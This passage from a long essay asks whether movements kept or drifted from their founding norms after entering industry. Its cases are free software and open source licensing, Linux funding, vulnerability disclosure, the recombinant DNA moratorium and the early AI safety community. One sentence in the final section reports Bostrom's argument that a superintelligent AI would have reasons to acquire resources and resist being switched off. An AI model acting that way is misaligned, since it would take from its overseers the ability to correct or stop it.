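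OSI changed the reasons the movement gave in public far more than it changed the movement's rules. It took its Open Source Definition from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system, and removed the references to Debian. The definition requires access to source code and the right to modify and redistribute it, and it forbids licences that exclude any group of people or field of work. OSI has since added only one clause, in 2004. The GNU Project itself says that nearly all open source programs are free software.

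*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) requires licences to allow modification so that software can evolve rapidly, and to allow business use because "We want commercial users to join our community". Stallman also wanted commercial users, but he believed users were owed the right to modify a program, whether or not it led to better software.

Stallman objected within two weeks. In *It's Still Free Software* (Stallman, 1998), he conceded that talking only about practical benefits had won many users. But he predicted that companies would later tempt those users back to proprietary software with practical advantages, and that people who had never learned to value freedom would have no reason to refuse. A year later Perens, who had drafted both Debian's guidelines and OSI's definition, reached much the same view. In *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*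 (Perens, 1999), he announced that he would work independently of OSI, which he feared was "drifting away" from the values on which he and Raymond had founded it.

Raymond himself probably didn't drift, because he had made the practical argument before the OSI existed. The wider movement changed partly through turnover. Stallman writes in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that most supporters of open source joined after the split and learned only the practical case. He has a stake in the dispute, but he also cites evidence that weakens his complaint. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed developers on a site that did not promote his ethics and found that a considerable fraction were still motivated by the belief that software should be free.

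Losing the original reasons mattered most when a situation arose that the rules did not cover. The TiVo video recorder ran Linux, and its maker published the source code as the GPL required. But the device would run only versions that the company had digitally signed. Owners could read and change the code but could not run their changed versions on the machine they had bought. By Stallman's reasoning this defeats freedom 1, while someone who mainly wants better code has little to complain about. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman had set up to support GNU, published a third version of the GPL that prohibits the practice. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, kept Linux on version 2 because he wanted manufacturers' improvements back and did not mind if they locked their hardware.

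### Who pays the people who write Linux?

Linux is also the best place to measure the movement's entry into industry, because there is a public record of who wrote each change to its kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware. Developers known to be unpaid wrote 14.6% of the changes in the 2012 edition of the kernel's development report. ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016) gives the later figures as 13.6% in 2013, 11.8% in 2014 and 7.7% in 2016. *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, 2017) puts the share at 8.2% and finds that paid developers did well over 85% of the work, even if everyone whose employer was unknown is counted as a volunteer.

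It is unclear whether the volunteers' share has fallen further since 2017. Known volunteers wrote 3.9% of the changes in the 6.19 kernel, released in February 2026, but the share from people with no known employer had grown from 4.1% to 9.8%. Some of those people may be volunteers, and the two groups together wrote a slightly larger share than in 2017.

Corbet and Kroah-Hartman think the main reason for the earlier decline is that companies quickly hire anyone who can get code into the kernel. If so, volunteers became insiders without leaving the project. Companies also brought in their own people. Of the 1,670 developers who first contributed during the period covered by the 2017 report, 999 already worked for a company when they sent their first change, and only 266 were known to be working in their own time.

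Of the thirteen developers who explained in the report why they contribute, most mentioned enjoyment, technical challenge or pay. Two gave reasons close to Stallman's. Steven Rostedt of VMware liked having "total control over your computer", and Thomas Gleixner believed in free and open source software but admitted that he also did it to earn a living. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded by companies, published the report, so these thirteen are hardly a random sample.

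Paying developers does not by itself give an employer control, and kernel developers work for many employers. Intel, the largest contributor, wrote 13.1% of the changes in the 2017 report, and 519 companies contributed. Power over what goes into the kernel is more concentrated. Maintainers decide which changes to accept from volunteers and employees, and staff of five organisations approved about 55% of the changes. Red Hat's staff alone approved 20.6%. These employers could influence the kernel through their staff, but the figures don't show whether any of them did. Because the companies compete, each has reason to object if a rival's maintainer starts to favour that rival.

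### Why Linux can hardly change its licence

The large number of contributors protects Linux's licence, whatever they believe. People who write code for the kernel, or their employers, keep the copyright in it. Torvalds released Linux under version 2 of the GPL without the usual clause that permits later versions, so even if all the leading maintainers decided to adopt version 3, they would need permission from everyone who owns code still in the kernel.

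Corbet and Kroah-Hartman counted 15,637 contributors between 2005 and 2017 alone. If 99% of them agreed, about 156 would not have. The maintainers would have to find and replace everything those people had written, or risk a lawsuit. Support from the most active developers would help only a little, since the top thirty wrote just under 16% of the changes. Some contributors have died, and some companies that owned code have closed. The number of permissions needed is smaller than the number of contributors, because later work has replaced some contributions and others are too slight for copyright to protect, but identifying these would itself be an enormous job.

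A company that writes its own program avoids these problems because it owns what its employees write and can ask outside contributors to sign an agreement that lets it release their code under other terms. When its executives want a new licence, its lawyers draft one and the company releases the next version under it, which can take as little as a day. If the old licence was permissive, the company may not need the agreements, because the licence already lets anyone put stricter terms on a new version.

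Concentrated ownership can also help keep a commitment. The Free Software Foundation asks contributors to many GNU programs to sign over their copyright, which let it move those programs to version 3 of the GPL. But the commitment then depends on whoever controls the copyright.

### How a firm can obey the licence and defeat its purpose

The GPL requires people to share a program's source code only when they distribute copies of the program. When Ana wrote her photo editor, customers had to receive a copy to use it. Now suppose a firm improves the editor, installs it on its own servers and lets customers edit their photos through a web browser. The customers receive only the edited photos. Because the firm never distributes the program, it can keep its improvements secret indefinitely without breaking the licence.

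The firm follows the licence exactly, so this is not decoupling. It can say that it is merely running software on its own machines, and this defence has some support in Stallman's ethics. He holds that someone who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs nobody. But the firm's customers depend on a program they can neither inspect nor change, which is the situation he set out to end.

The movement responded with another licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). It requires anyone who modifies a program and offers it to the public over a network to give those users the modified source code. But a firm that runs the program unmodified has no new code to publish, and the licence does not cover the separate programs that a hosting business uses for billing or backups. Even with the source code, customers cannot change the copy on the firm's server and have to set up their own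 server instead.

The same gap worried some companies that gave away a database or similar tool and made money by hosting it or selling extra features. Amazon and other cloud providers could host the same software and keep the income, so four of these companies changed their licences.

| Company and product | Old licence | New licence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database (2018) | AGPL | Server Side Public License | Amazon launched its own compatible database in 2019. |
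| Elastic, maker of the search engine Elasticsearch (2021) | Apache, permissive | A choice of the Server Side Public License or Elastic's own | Amazon started a rival version, OpenSearch. Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024. |
| HashiCorp, maker of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services (2023) | Mozilla Public License, a weak copyleft | Business Source License | Rival firms and users started OpenTofu. |
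| Redis, a database (2024) | BSD, permissive | A choice of the Server Side Public License or Redis's own | Cloud companies backed a rival version, Valkey. Redis added the AGPL as an option in 2025. |

MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License, which requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the source code of nearly everything that runs the service. This could be seen as extending copyleft to cloud services. OSI disagreed because its definition forbids licences that restrict a field of business, such as hosting. MongoDB's own conduct is a stronger reason to doubt that it wanted cloud customers to have the four freedoms. As the copyright owner, it does not have to obey the licence, and it has not published the software behind its own hosting service. HashiCorp's new licence bars competitors from using new versions commercially for up to four years, and HashiCorp did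 not claim that it extended copyleft.

The companies' complaint was still reasonable, because they paid most of the programmers while much richer firms sold the result. But they had chosen open licences to attract users and contributors, and they changed the terms after those people had joined. The change looks more like norms drifting under competition than a repair to copyleft.

The open licences limited what the companies could take back. The GNU Project does not count a licence as free if the developer can revoke it, so a company can change the terms only for new versions. Anyone can develop the last open version separately, which programmers call *forking*. OpenTofu and Valkey both began as forks, and the Linux Foundation hosts them.

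A fork of a large program needs paid engineers, and Valkey got them from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Stallman had defended the right to change and share programs as a protection for users against powerful developers. Here, some of the world's largest companies used that right against a much smaller one. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, acknowledged in 2025 that the new licence had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Neither Redis nor Elastic went back to its permissive licence. Both instead added the AGPL, an OSI-approved licence that requires more of hosting companies than the permissive licences did.

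### Does open source AI need open data?

The movement's latest dispute is over what "open source" means for artificial intelligence. Developers write code that processes a large body of training data to produce a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Many companies publish the weights but not the data, and some then call the model open source, which critics call "openwashing". The word "open" is appealing, and OpenAI kept it in its name after it stopped publishing its best models. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) cannot sue over misuse of "open source" because the American trademark office refused to register the phrase in the late 1990s, finding it too descriptive.

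OSI began work on an AI definition in 2022 and released version 1.0 in October 2024. The definition requires developers to publish the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to release all the data, as BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) reported. A system can therefore qualify even if its developer cannot lawfully share some of the data, such as medical records.

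The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defended the rule with a test it had written decades earlier, that source code is whatever form programmers prefer for modifying a program. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data. This is often true, since they can adjust the weights by training the model further on their own examples. But it does not hold for someone who wants to remove a flaw that came from the original data, and only the model's developers can retrain it from the start. OSI also accepts that the data are important for studying a model, and study is one of the freedoms the definition is supposed to protect. Its case is therefore much stronger on modification than on study.

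OSI adapted its definition to accommodate medical data, but the Free Software Foundation kept its own. In October 2024 the Foundation announced that it could not call a machine learning system free unless the training data were free too. It said that a developer might have a good moral reason to withhold personal data, and that using the resulting system might then be excusable, but it would still call the system nonfree.

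OSI had drafted the definition through public meetings and consultations, and some participants distrusted the process. One of them asked in *Training data access*, a discussion on OSI's forum, whether OSI would give up its historical principles if most of the people it had classed as stakeholders wanted to restrict distribution. OSI's board chair, Carlo Piana, called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair".

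OSI had something to gain from a looser rule, because a definition that required all the training data would have excluded nearly every widely used model, and AI companies might have ignored it. Yet OSI has also refused to recognise Meta's Llama models, whose licence restricts some uses, although Meta was the best-known company to call its models open source. This suggests that OSI was not only trying to please the industry.

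A year after the definition's release, FOSS Force (2025) reported criticism that openwashing was as much of a problem as before. Perens, who co-founded OSI and remained a critic of it, added that most AI vendors, most glaringly Meta, did not accept its authority.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has kept version 1.0 of the definition in place but reopened the discussion. It held the first in a series of meetings in North Carolina on 21 October 2026, and OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) presents the series as a chance to discuss the definition's future. Meanwhile, OSI's arguments have moved closer to Stallman's. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) judges AI models by what they mean for the four software freedoms. OSI's founders avoided that language in 1998, when they wanted to win over business.

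## Did earlier movements that warned of danger keep their norms better?

Hobbyists and free software advocates mostly wanted to give people control over computers. Computer security researchers and the first genetic engineers wanted to prevent harm, but neither group kept its first rule for long. Many security researchers stopped publishing every detail of the flaws they found. Biologists lifted a moratorium on their own experiments after seven months, then relaxed the rules that replaced it. Because these rules were a means to safety, they would lose their justification if the danger turned out to be small or something else prevented it better. Stallman, by contrast, thought users were owed source code whatever the results.

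### Why hackers published flaws in full

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its maker meant to prevent, such as reading another person's password. In the early 1990s, official advisories about vulnerabilities were often vague. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993 so anyone could post the details. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes the list as a centre of the movement for *full disclosure*, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw, sometimes including code that exploits it.

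Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers often already knew about the flaws, so publishing them helped the people who ran computer systems catch up. They also wanted to shame software companies into fixing their products. Opponents replied that full disclosure armed attackers and that the pressure on companies amounted to extortion. The companies' responses did not help their case. When a programmer released a tool in 1997 that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw.

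The L0pht, a group of Boston hackers who had begun sharing a loft in 1992, went further and wrote a program that unscrambled the passwords. Experts had said this would take thousands of years, but the program did it in days or sometimes hours. In May 1998 seven members testified to a U.S. Senate committee under their hacker names. Mudge (Peiter Zatko) told the senators that vendors often "would not improve the software until we actually went public".

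### What changed when the L0pht joined a company

LOpht's members had day jobs and wanted to earn a living from their research. In January 2000 they merged with @stake, a new security consultancy with $10 million in venture capital. *LOpht in Transition* (Fitzgerald, 2007) reports that @stake told them they could continue their research.

Some hackers accused them of selling out. In an oral history, Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), Mudge compares the choice to a garage band signing with a record label, which might water down the message but would bring it to a much larger audience. Weld Pond (Chris Wysopal) recalls that members wanted both full-time jobs and to go on exactly as before, at a time when almost nobody paid for research. The investors brought in a new chief executive, who fired Space Rogue, another of the seven who had testified. The others did not fight the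 decision, and one still apologises to him for it.

Wysopal's public statements show how the group's position on disclosure changed. Writing as Weld Pond after a hacker conference in the summer of 2000, he defended full disclosure in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* but favoured telling the vendor first. He wrote that Microsoft and Lotus had recently produced fixes within two weeks, and that most researchers, amateur or professional, already went to the vendor before going public. In December, he assured Bugtraq's readers in *@stake Advisory Notification Format* (Weld Pond, 2000) that @stake was "committed to full disclosure" and was withholding nothing.

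Less than eleven months later, @stake and four other security firms joined Microsoft in a coalition against full disclosure. For thirty days after their first public notice of a flaw, members would withhold demonstration code and any details that could help an attacker. Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, names Wysopal as the plan's chief architect.

Changed circumstances can explain why researchers began to tell vendors first. Once vendors fixed flaws promptly, researchers could report a flaw to them without expecting it to be buried. Amateurs with no employer to please had reached the same conclusion.

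The thirty days of silence are harder to reconcile with Wysopal's earlier reasons. He had argued in 2000 that secrecy would favour skilled attackers who could find flaws for themselves. He and Steve Christey of the research organisation MITRE later warned vendors, in the draft internet standard *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002), not to assume that withholding details would prevent attacks. Some new evidence supported a delay, because the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001 spread through many computers whose owners had not installed available fixes, and a delay gives such owners more time.

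The plan also suited the coalition's members. During the thirty days they could share the details with one another and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, called this "an information cartel". Marc Maiffret of eEye, a firm that had found serious holes in Microsoft's software, thought the plan would spare Microsoft embarrassment. Both critics had interests of their own, since eEye's discoveries brought it attention and Levy was an executive of the company that published Poulsen's article.

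Wysopal said he wanted equally strict standards for vendors. The draft he wrote with Christey required vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days and asked them to try to fix the flaw within thirty. But it asked researchers to grant more time to any vendor acting in good faith, so a polite vendor could delay a fix for a long time. The coalition became the Organization for Internet Safety, which published its own guidelines in 2003. Fisher (2004), in *OIS Fights Internet Danger*, reports that security experts criticised those guidelines too.

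The thirty-day silence was probably partly drift. @stake had a commercial reason to please Microsoft, and researchers outside the coalition saw the same worms and kept to full disclosure. This conclusion is only moderately certain, because the worms could also plausibly explain the silence and most of the evidence comes from one man's public statements.

### The dismissal of Dan Geer

Dan Geer was @stake's chief technology officer, and the prospect of working with him had helped persuade the L0pht to join. On 24 September 2003 he and six other experts published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft's dominance (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that because so many computers ran Windows, one attack could spread to nearly all of them, and that organisations should use a wider mix of software. A trade association backed by Microsoft's rivals distributed the report. Microsoft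 was a client of @stake, which announced the day after publication that Geer no longer worked there.

Accounts of Geer's departure from @stake conflict. @stake said he had left on Tuesday, the day before the report came out. Geer said the company told him of it on Wednesday, and he had introduced himself to reporters that morning as an @stake employee. *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing* (Fitzgerald, 2003) reports that Microsoft denied any part in the matter but said @stake had contacted it late on Tuesday night to express disappointment in the report.

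@stake flatly denied that Geer's dismissal had anything to do with Microsoft being a client. But an unnamed official at the company told *Computerworld* that Geer should have known Microsoft was a client, and that the issue was "ethics and respect for clients". Stormwalker (2003) posted the passage in *More on Dan Geer*, a message to a mailing list for supporters of full disclosure.

If the official was right, Geer lost his job because @stake depended on Microsoft's money, whether or not anyone at Microsoft asked for his dismissal. Geer thought that a powerful enough company would not need to ask. The dismissal suggests that @stake's insiders could not safely say some things in public. It doesn't prove that @stake had stopped caring about secure software, since many consultancies would object if a senior officer attacked a client with help from the client's rivals.

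University researchers may not have been much freer. Geer said he had asked nine academics to sign the report and all of them found it "too hot for their position" (Fisher 2003, *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*). Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, whom Geer had approached, said he had declined for other reasons, but he was appalled by the firing.

### Paying hackers for their silence

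In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began to hire its former critics. One of them, Window Snyder, came from @stake and started a conference that brought hackers to Microsoft. In *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), a history based on dozens of interviews, Goerzen and Coleman argue that full disclosure had helped make hackers employable by letting them display their skill in public and present themselves as defenders of ordinary users.

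Hackers and vendors together worked out *coordinated disclosure*, under which a researcher publishes a flaw only after the vendor has fixed it or failed to take it seriously. In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman credit the earlier confrontations with much of the protection software users now have. But they conclude that many hackers "lost their oppositional edge" once they entered industry. Others stayed outside and turned to political activism or to helping dissidents protect themselves from surveillance.

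Many companies now also run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders who report flaws. To be paid, the finder usually has to follow the company's rules, which often forbid publishing without permission, sometimes even after the flaw has been fixed. Under such rules, a researcher who finds a flaw that would earn her $5,000 can either publish it and lose the money, or take the money and let the vendor decide what the public learns, a decision researchers made themselves under full disclosure.

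This is resource dependence on a small scale. It influences even people who still believe in full disclosure, and it may have the strongest effect on those who need the money. Data & Society's *Bounty everything* (2022) portrays bounty hunters as insecure gig workers. Katie Moussouris, who joined @stake and later started Microsoft's first bounty programme, accepts that hacking lost some of its purity when it became a business. But she points to the paid opportunities it has opened to many people, who might once have risked prison for the same work.

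### Do fixed deadlines still put pressure on vendors?

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's software and in other companies'. Its researchers had tried coordinated disclosure for more than a decade, but many fixes had taken over six months and some had never come. They decided instead to publish the details of any flaw that a vendor had not fixed within 90 days of their report (Project Zero, 2019). A vendor could get up to 14 extra days, but only by committing to release a fix in that time. This was stricter than the 2002 draft, under which a vendor acting in good faith could get more time even without a nearly finished fix.

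Vendors have mostly met the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks. Only 60 became public without a fix. There is no comparison group to show how much of this was due to the deadline, but the team remembers vendors doing far worse in the years before it.

The deadline survived inside a large company partly because of who pays for it. @stake's clients included vendors whose flaws it might have to publish. Google funds Project Zero and loses little when a rival's flaws become public. Google's own products are a harder test, and Project Zero says it treats flaws in Chrome and Android like any others. In July 2025 it increased the pressure on vendors when it began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product were affected and when the deadline would expire (Willis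 (2025)).

Artificial intelligence has since made flaws much easier to find. The team now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Google has also found that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately.

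Project Zero responded on 13 November 2026 by simplifying its rule and announcing shorter deadlines. When a vendor fixed a flaw on time, Project Zero used to wait 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the fix. It now publishes 90 days after the report in nearly every case, and this period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, Project Zero now publishes the details on day 90, whereas under the old rule it would have published them on day 77. Under the 60-day rule, if a vendor needs 85 days to fix a flaw, Project Zero will publish the details 25 days before the fix is ready.

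Project Zero still enforces its deadline and is making it stricter. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts only five exceptions in twelve years. The first shorter deadline has yet to take effect, and it is unclear whether vendors can keep up. Vendors warned the team that they might fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones, or stop trying to meet the deadline if it was impossible. Silvanovich gives these concerns as reasons for shortening the period gradually.

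Project Zero used to argue that publishing unfixed flaws did little harm, because there were few of them and turning a report into a working attack took a lot of effort. AI undermines both points but strengthens a different argument, that attackers will probably find the flaws anyway. The new policy depends mainly on that argument.

This revision looks much more like a response to changed circumstances than like drift. Project Zero had cited the risk that attackers would find the same flaws as a reason for deadlines years earlier, and Google's own engineers now have less time too. The team no longer has to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw is fixed, but insiders who wanted an easier life would be very unlikely to cut everyone's deadline by two thirds.

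### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the resulting "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

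In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop such organisms from spreading. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. The guidelines banned some experiments and required others to use specially sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, or both. The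 guidelines were voluntary for private companies.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from January 1979, and further revisions in the early 1980s let most of the work take place in ordinary laboratories. It cited several kinds of evidence:

- Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported a consensus that foreign DNA could not turn K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into a germ that caused epidemics. The strain had spent decades in laboratories and survived poorly in the gut.
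- Biologists discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out. Random pieces of animal DNA would therefore seldom produce a working protein in bacteria, although this did not apply to genes from which scientists had already removed those stretches.
- NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. In a related experiment, they injected mice with a virus of bacteria that carried two joined copies of the polyoma DNA. This did cause some infections, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

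Many of the scientists involved regard this as a plain case of learning. Their best example is the microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who called for a broader halt than Berg's in 1974 and then led the work to build a weakened strain of K-12. In 1977 he told the NIH that this work had convinced him that experiments with such strains posed almost no danger to people.

The historian Susan Wright disputes this in a 1986 article and in her book *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that scientists' interests and the politics of the time did much to produce the consensus. By 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily halted some research at Harvard, and Congress was considering bills to regulate the field. Biologists feared losing control of their work, and companies and rival countries were starting to compete with them. Wright shows that experts invited to small meetings replaced a broad set of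 questions about hazards with a narrower one, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. Participants at Falmouth also discussed whether K-12 might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria, but Gorbach's summary, which circulated long before the full proceedings, gave far more prominence to the reassuring conclusion.

Some facts about the signers of the 1974 letter support her. Herbert Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, while the strictest rules were in force. James Watson argued against further restrictions at Asilomar, before most of the reassuring evidence existed. Nearly every later revision of the rules also made biologists' work easier, as one would expect from drift.

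However, the same biologists had imposed the moratorium on themselves, even though it held back their own research. They had also said in advance that better evaluation of the hazards could end it, although they did not specify which results would be good enough. Most of the specialists at Falmouth did not do recombinant DNA research and had less to gain from looser rules, but the NIH had sponsored their meeting and also funded the research they were judging.

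In 2008, Berg wrote that scientists had since done millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. This is good evidence that the biologists were right to relax the rules, but not that they knew enough in 1977 to do so.

The case for learning is stronger here than in @stake's turn against full disclosure, because the biologists had stated a condition beforehand and some of the evidence came from people with less to gain or lose. It is strongest for K-12, the strain they studied most, and weaker for other organisms and for the speed of the changes, where Wright's account of the political pressure explains a good deal. Neither side offers much evidence about the use of recombinant DNA in weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. The organisers of Asilomar had left both subjects off the agenda, so the biologists made no commitments about them there.

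## What did the AI safety community ask of itself before it had power?

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 already knew how to do them, whereas people began to worry about advanced AI long before anyone knew how to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the first organisation devoted to the subject, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, says in its own history that its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans.

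Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to believe that a smarter-than-human machine would not automatically share human values. His institute, later renamed MIRI, turned most of its research to that problem, now called *alignment*. The change looks like learning, because Yudkowsky had wanted smarter machines to benefit humanity, and the same reason counted against building one that might not. No AI safety industry existed yet to reward the change, although most of the evidence about the change comes from Yudkowsky and MIRI.

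Even then, the institute did not oppose AI. For years it hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself, meaning a machine far more capable than any person. So someone from this community who later took a job building AI was not necessarily switching sides.

### Five early norms

The community had no charter, but five norms recur in what its members wrote and did before AI became a large industry:

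- Don't speed up AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems are able to do. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote that progress on safety should outpace progress on capabilities.
- Be careful about publishing dangerous ideas. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm in a 2011 paper, and MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018.
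- Speak frankly about extinction. Yudkowsky did so in a 2008 book chapter. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".
- Put the cause before one's own organisation. Bostrom argued in 2014 that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, which leaves little room for loyalty to one laboratory.
- Persuade AI researchers quietly instead of campaigning in public. In January 2015 the organisers of the community's first big meeting with leading AI researchers kept journalists out.

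Only MIRI's publication rule came close to being a commitment in the strict sense. The others were habits, or principles too loose for an outsider to check. The rule about capabilities, for example, compared the speed of safety research with the speed of capabilities research. If safety research advances three times as fast as before and capabilities advance twice as fast, safety has gained relative to capabilities, but dangerous AI still arrives sooner. An employee of an AI company could therefore sincerely claim to follow the rule while helping the company advance capabilities faster.

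It was also hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI systems on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. They meant it as a step towards alignment, but it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. The number of papers on the method rose from about 25 in 2021 to nearly 1,800 in 2025. Members of the community still disagree about whether it did more for safety or for capabilities.

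People followed the norm of frankness unevenly. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of AI companies were warning of extinction before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed, which is good evidence that the warnings did not begin as advertising. But the open letter from the 2015 meeting covered AI's benefits and "potential pitfalls" without mentioning extinction. Many members were blunter with each other than with the researchers they hoped to win over.

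### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote that the organisation was trying to become less confused about how to reliably aim a mind at a goal, and that the same understanding might help others build more powerful AI.

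Soares explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which shows users how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing them might bring dangerous AI closer if they resembled probability theory. MIRI could not tell in advance which they would resemble, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

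MIRI also had reasons for the policy that had little to do with danger. Its researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to consider an idea's consequences before mentioning it. Soares thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research. MIRI also wanted less pressure to justify its intuitions to a wide audience.

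MIRI acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to work with outside researchers. Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of MIRI's research. They could see that MIRI was publishing less, but not what it was holding back or whether any of it was dangerous, so they could only partly check whether MIRI was following its own rule.

Soares did not ask other organisations to do the same. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful mainly because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, but most safety researchers kept publishing. Computer security researchers had defended full disclosure partly because attackers often already knew about the flaws, whereas MIRI was worried about ideas that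 perhaps nobody had thought of yet.

MIRI's later conduct is some evidence that it put the cause first. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research would succeed in time, and MIRI now says openly that its efforts failed, which few organisations say about their main programme. But like the March of Dimes, it found new work instead of closing, and from 2023 it turned to warning the public.

### How the community got into the companies

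Some members were close to the industry from the start. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that MIRI had co-founded. Thiel was one of DeepMind's first big investors and also gave money to MIRI.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to many more people, and scientists found a book by an Oxford philosopher easier to take seriously than a series of blog posts. Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. People would therefore need to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one.

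The Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, invited leading AI researchers from universities and companies to the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico to discuss safety with people who had worried about it for years. Many of them signed the open letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Soon afterwards Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

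More money came from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, spent about $1.2 million on technical AI safety in 2015 and $43 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI. The movement's donors were funding a company, whereas theories of resource dependence usually start with a movement that needs an industry's money.

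Effective altruists also gave career advice, and many came to recommend jobs at the companies building AI. They argued that someone would build advanced AI whatever the community did, and that decisions inside a few companies would matter most. They said a worried researcher at one of these companies could study the newest models and argue for caution, and that if she refused the job, the company would hire someone less worried.

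The last step is the weakest. The company may not find anyone as good, so her refusal might slow it down a little. If she accepts, her work may speed it up, and she may come to depend on her salary and her colleagues' good opinion. Even so, few people in the community in 2018 considered such a job a betrayal. When MIRI announced its secrecy policy, it praised Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, as a top-tier researcher working directly on the core problems of alignment.

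### Should the community have tried to slow AI down?

In 2022 Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular in the community, tried to explain why people who feared that AI might kill everyone were on such good terms with the companies building it. He compared this to oil companies and Greenpeace belonging to a single "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties. He noted that safety advocates had founded the leading companies, and that DeepMind's founders may have hoped that one careful team with a clear lead would have time to check its work.

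Alexander thought the case for turning against the companies was weak. Shaming them would most hurt the ones that responded to shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Less careful rivals, such as Facebook or China, might then take the lead. The companies also employed good safety teams, gave them access to the latest models, and might agree to common rules. A hostile movement could lose all of this, along with the goodwill of the young AI researchers it wanted to recruit.

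The companies could take away most of these benefits. Alexander was describing resource dependence, and he thought the benefits justified it. His reasons could still be sound, because safety researchers do need models to study, but the dependence gave people with jobs or friends at the companies a motive to find those reasons convincing. The argument about rivals also relied on a race that the community had helped to start.

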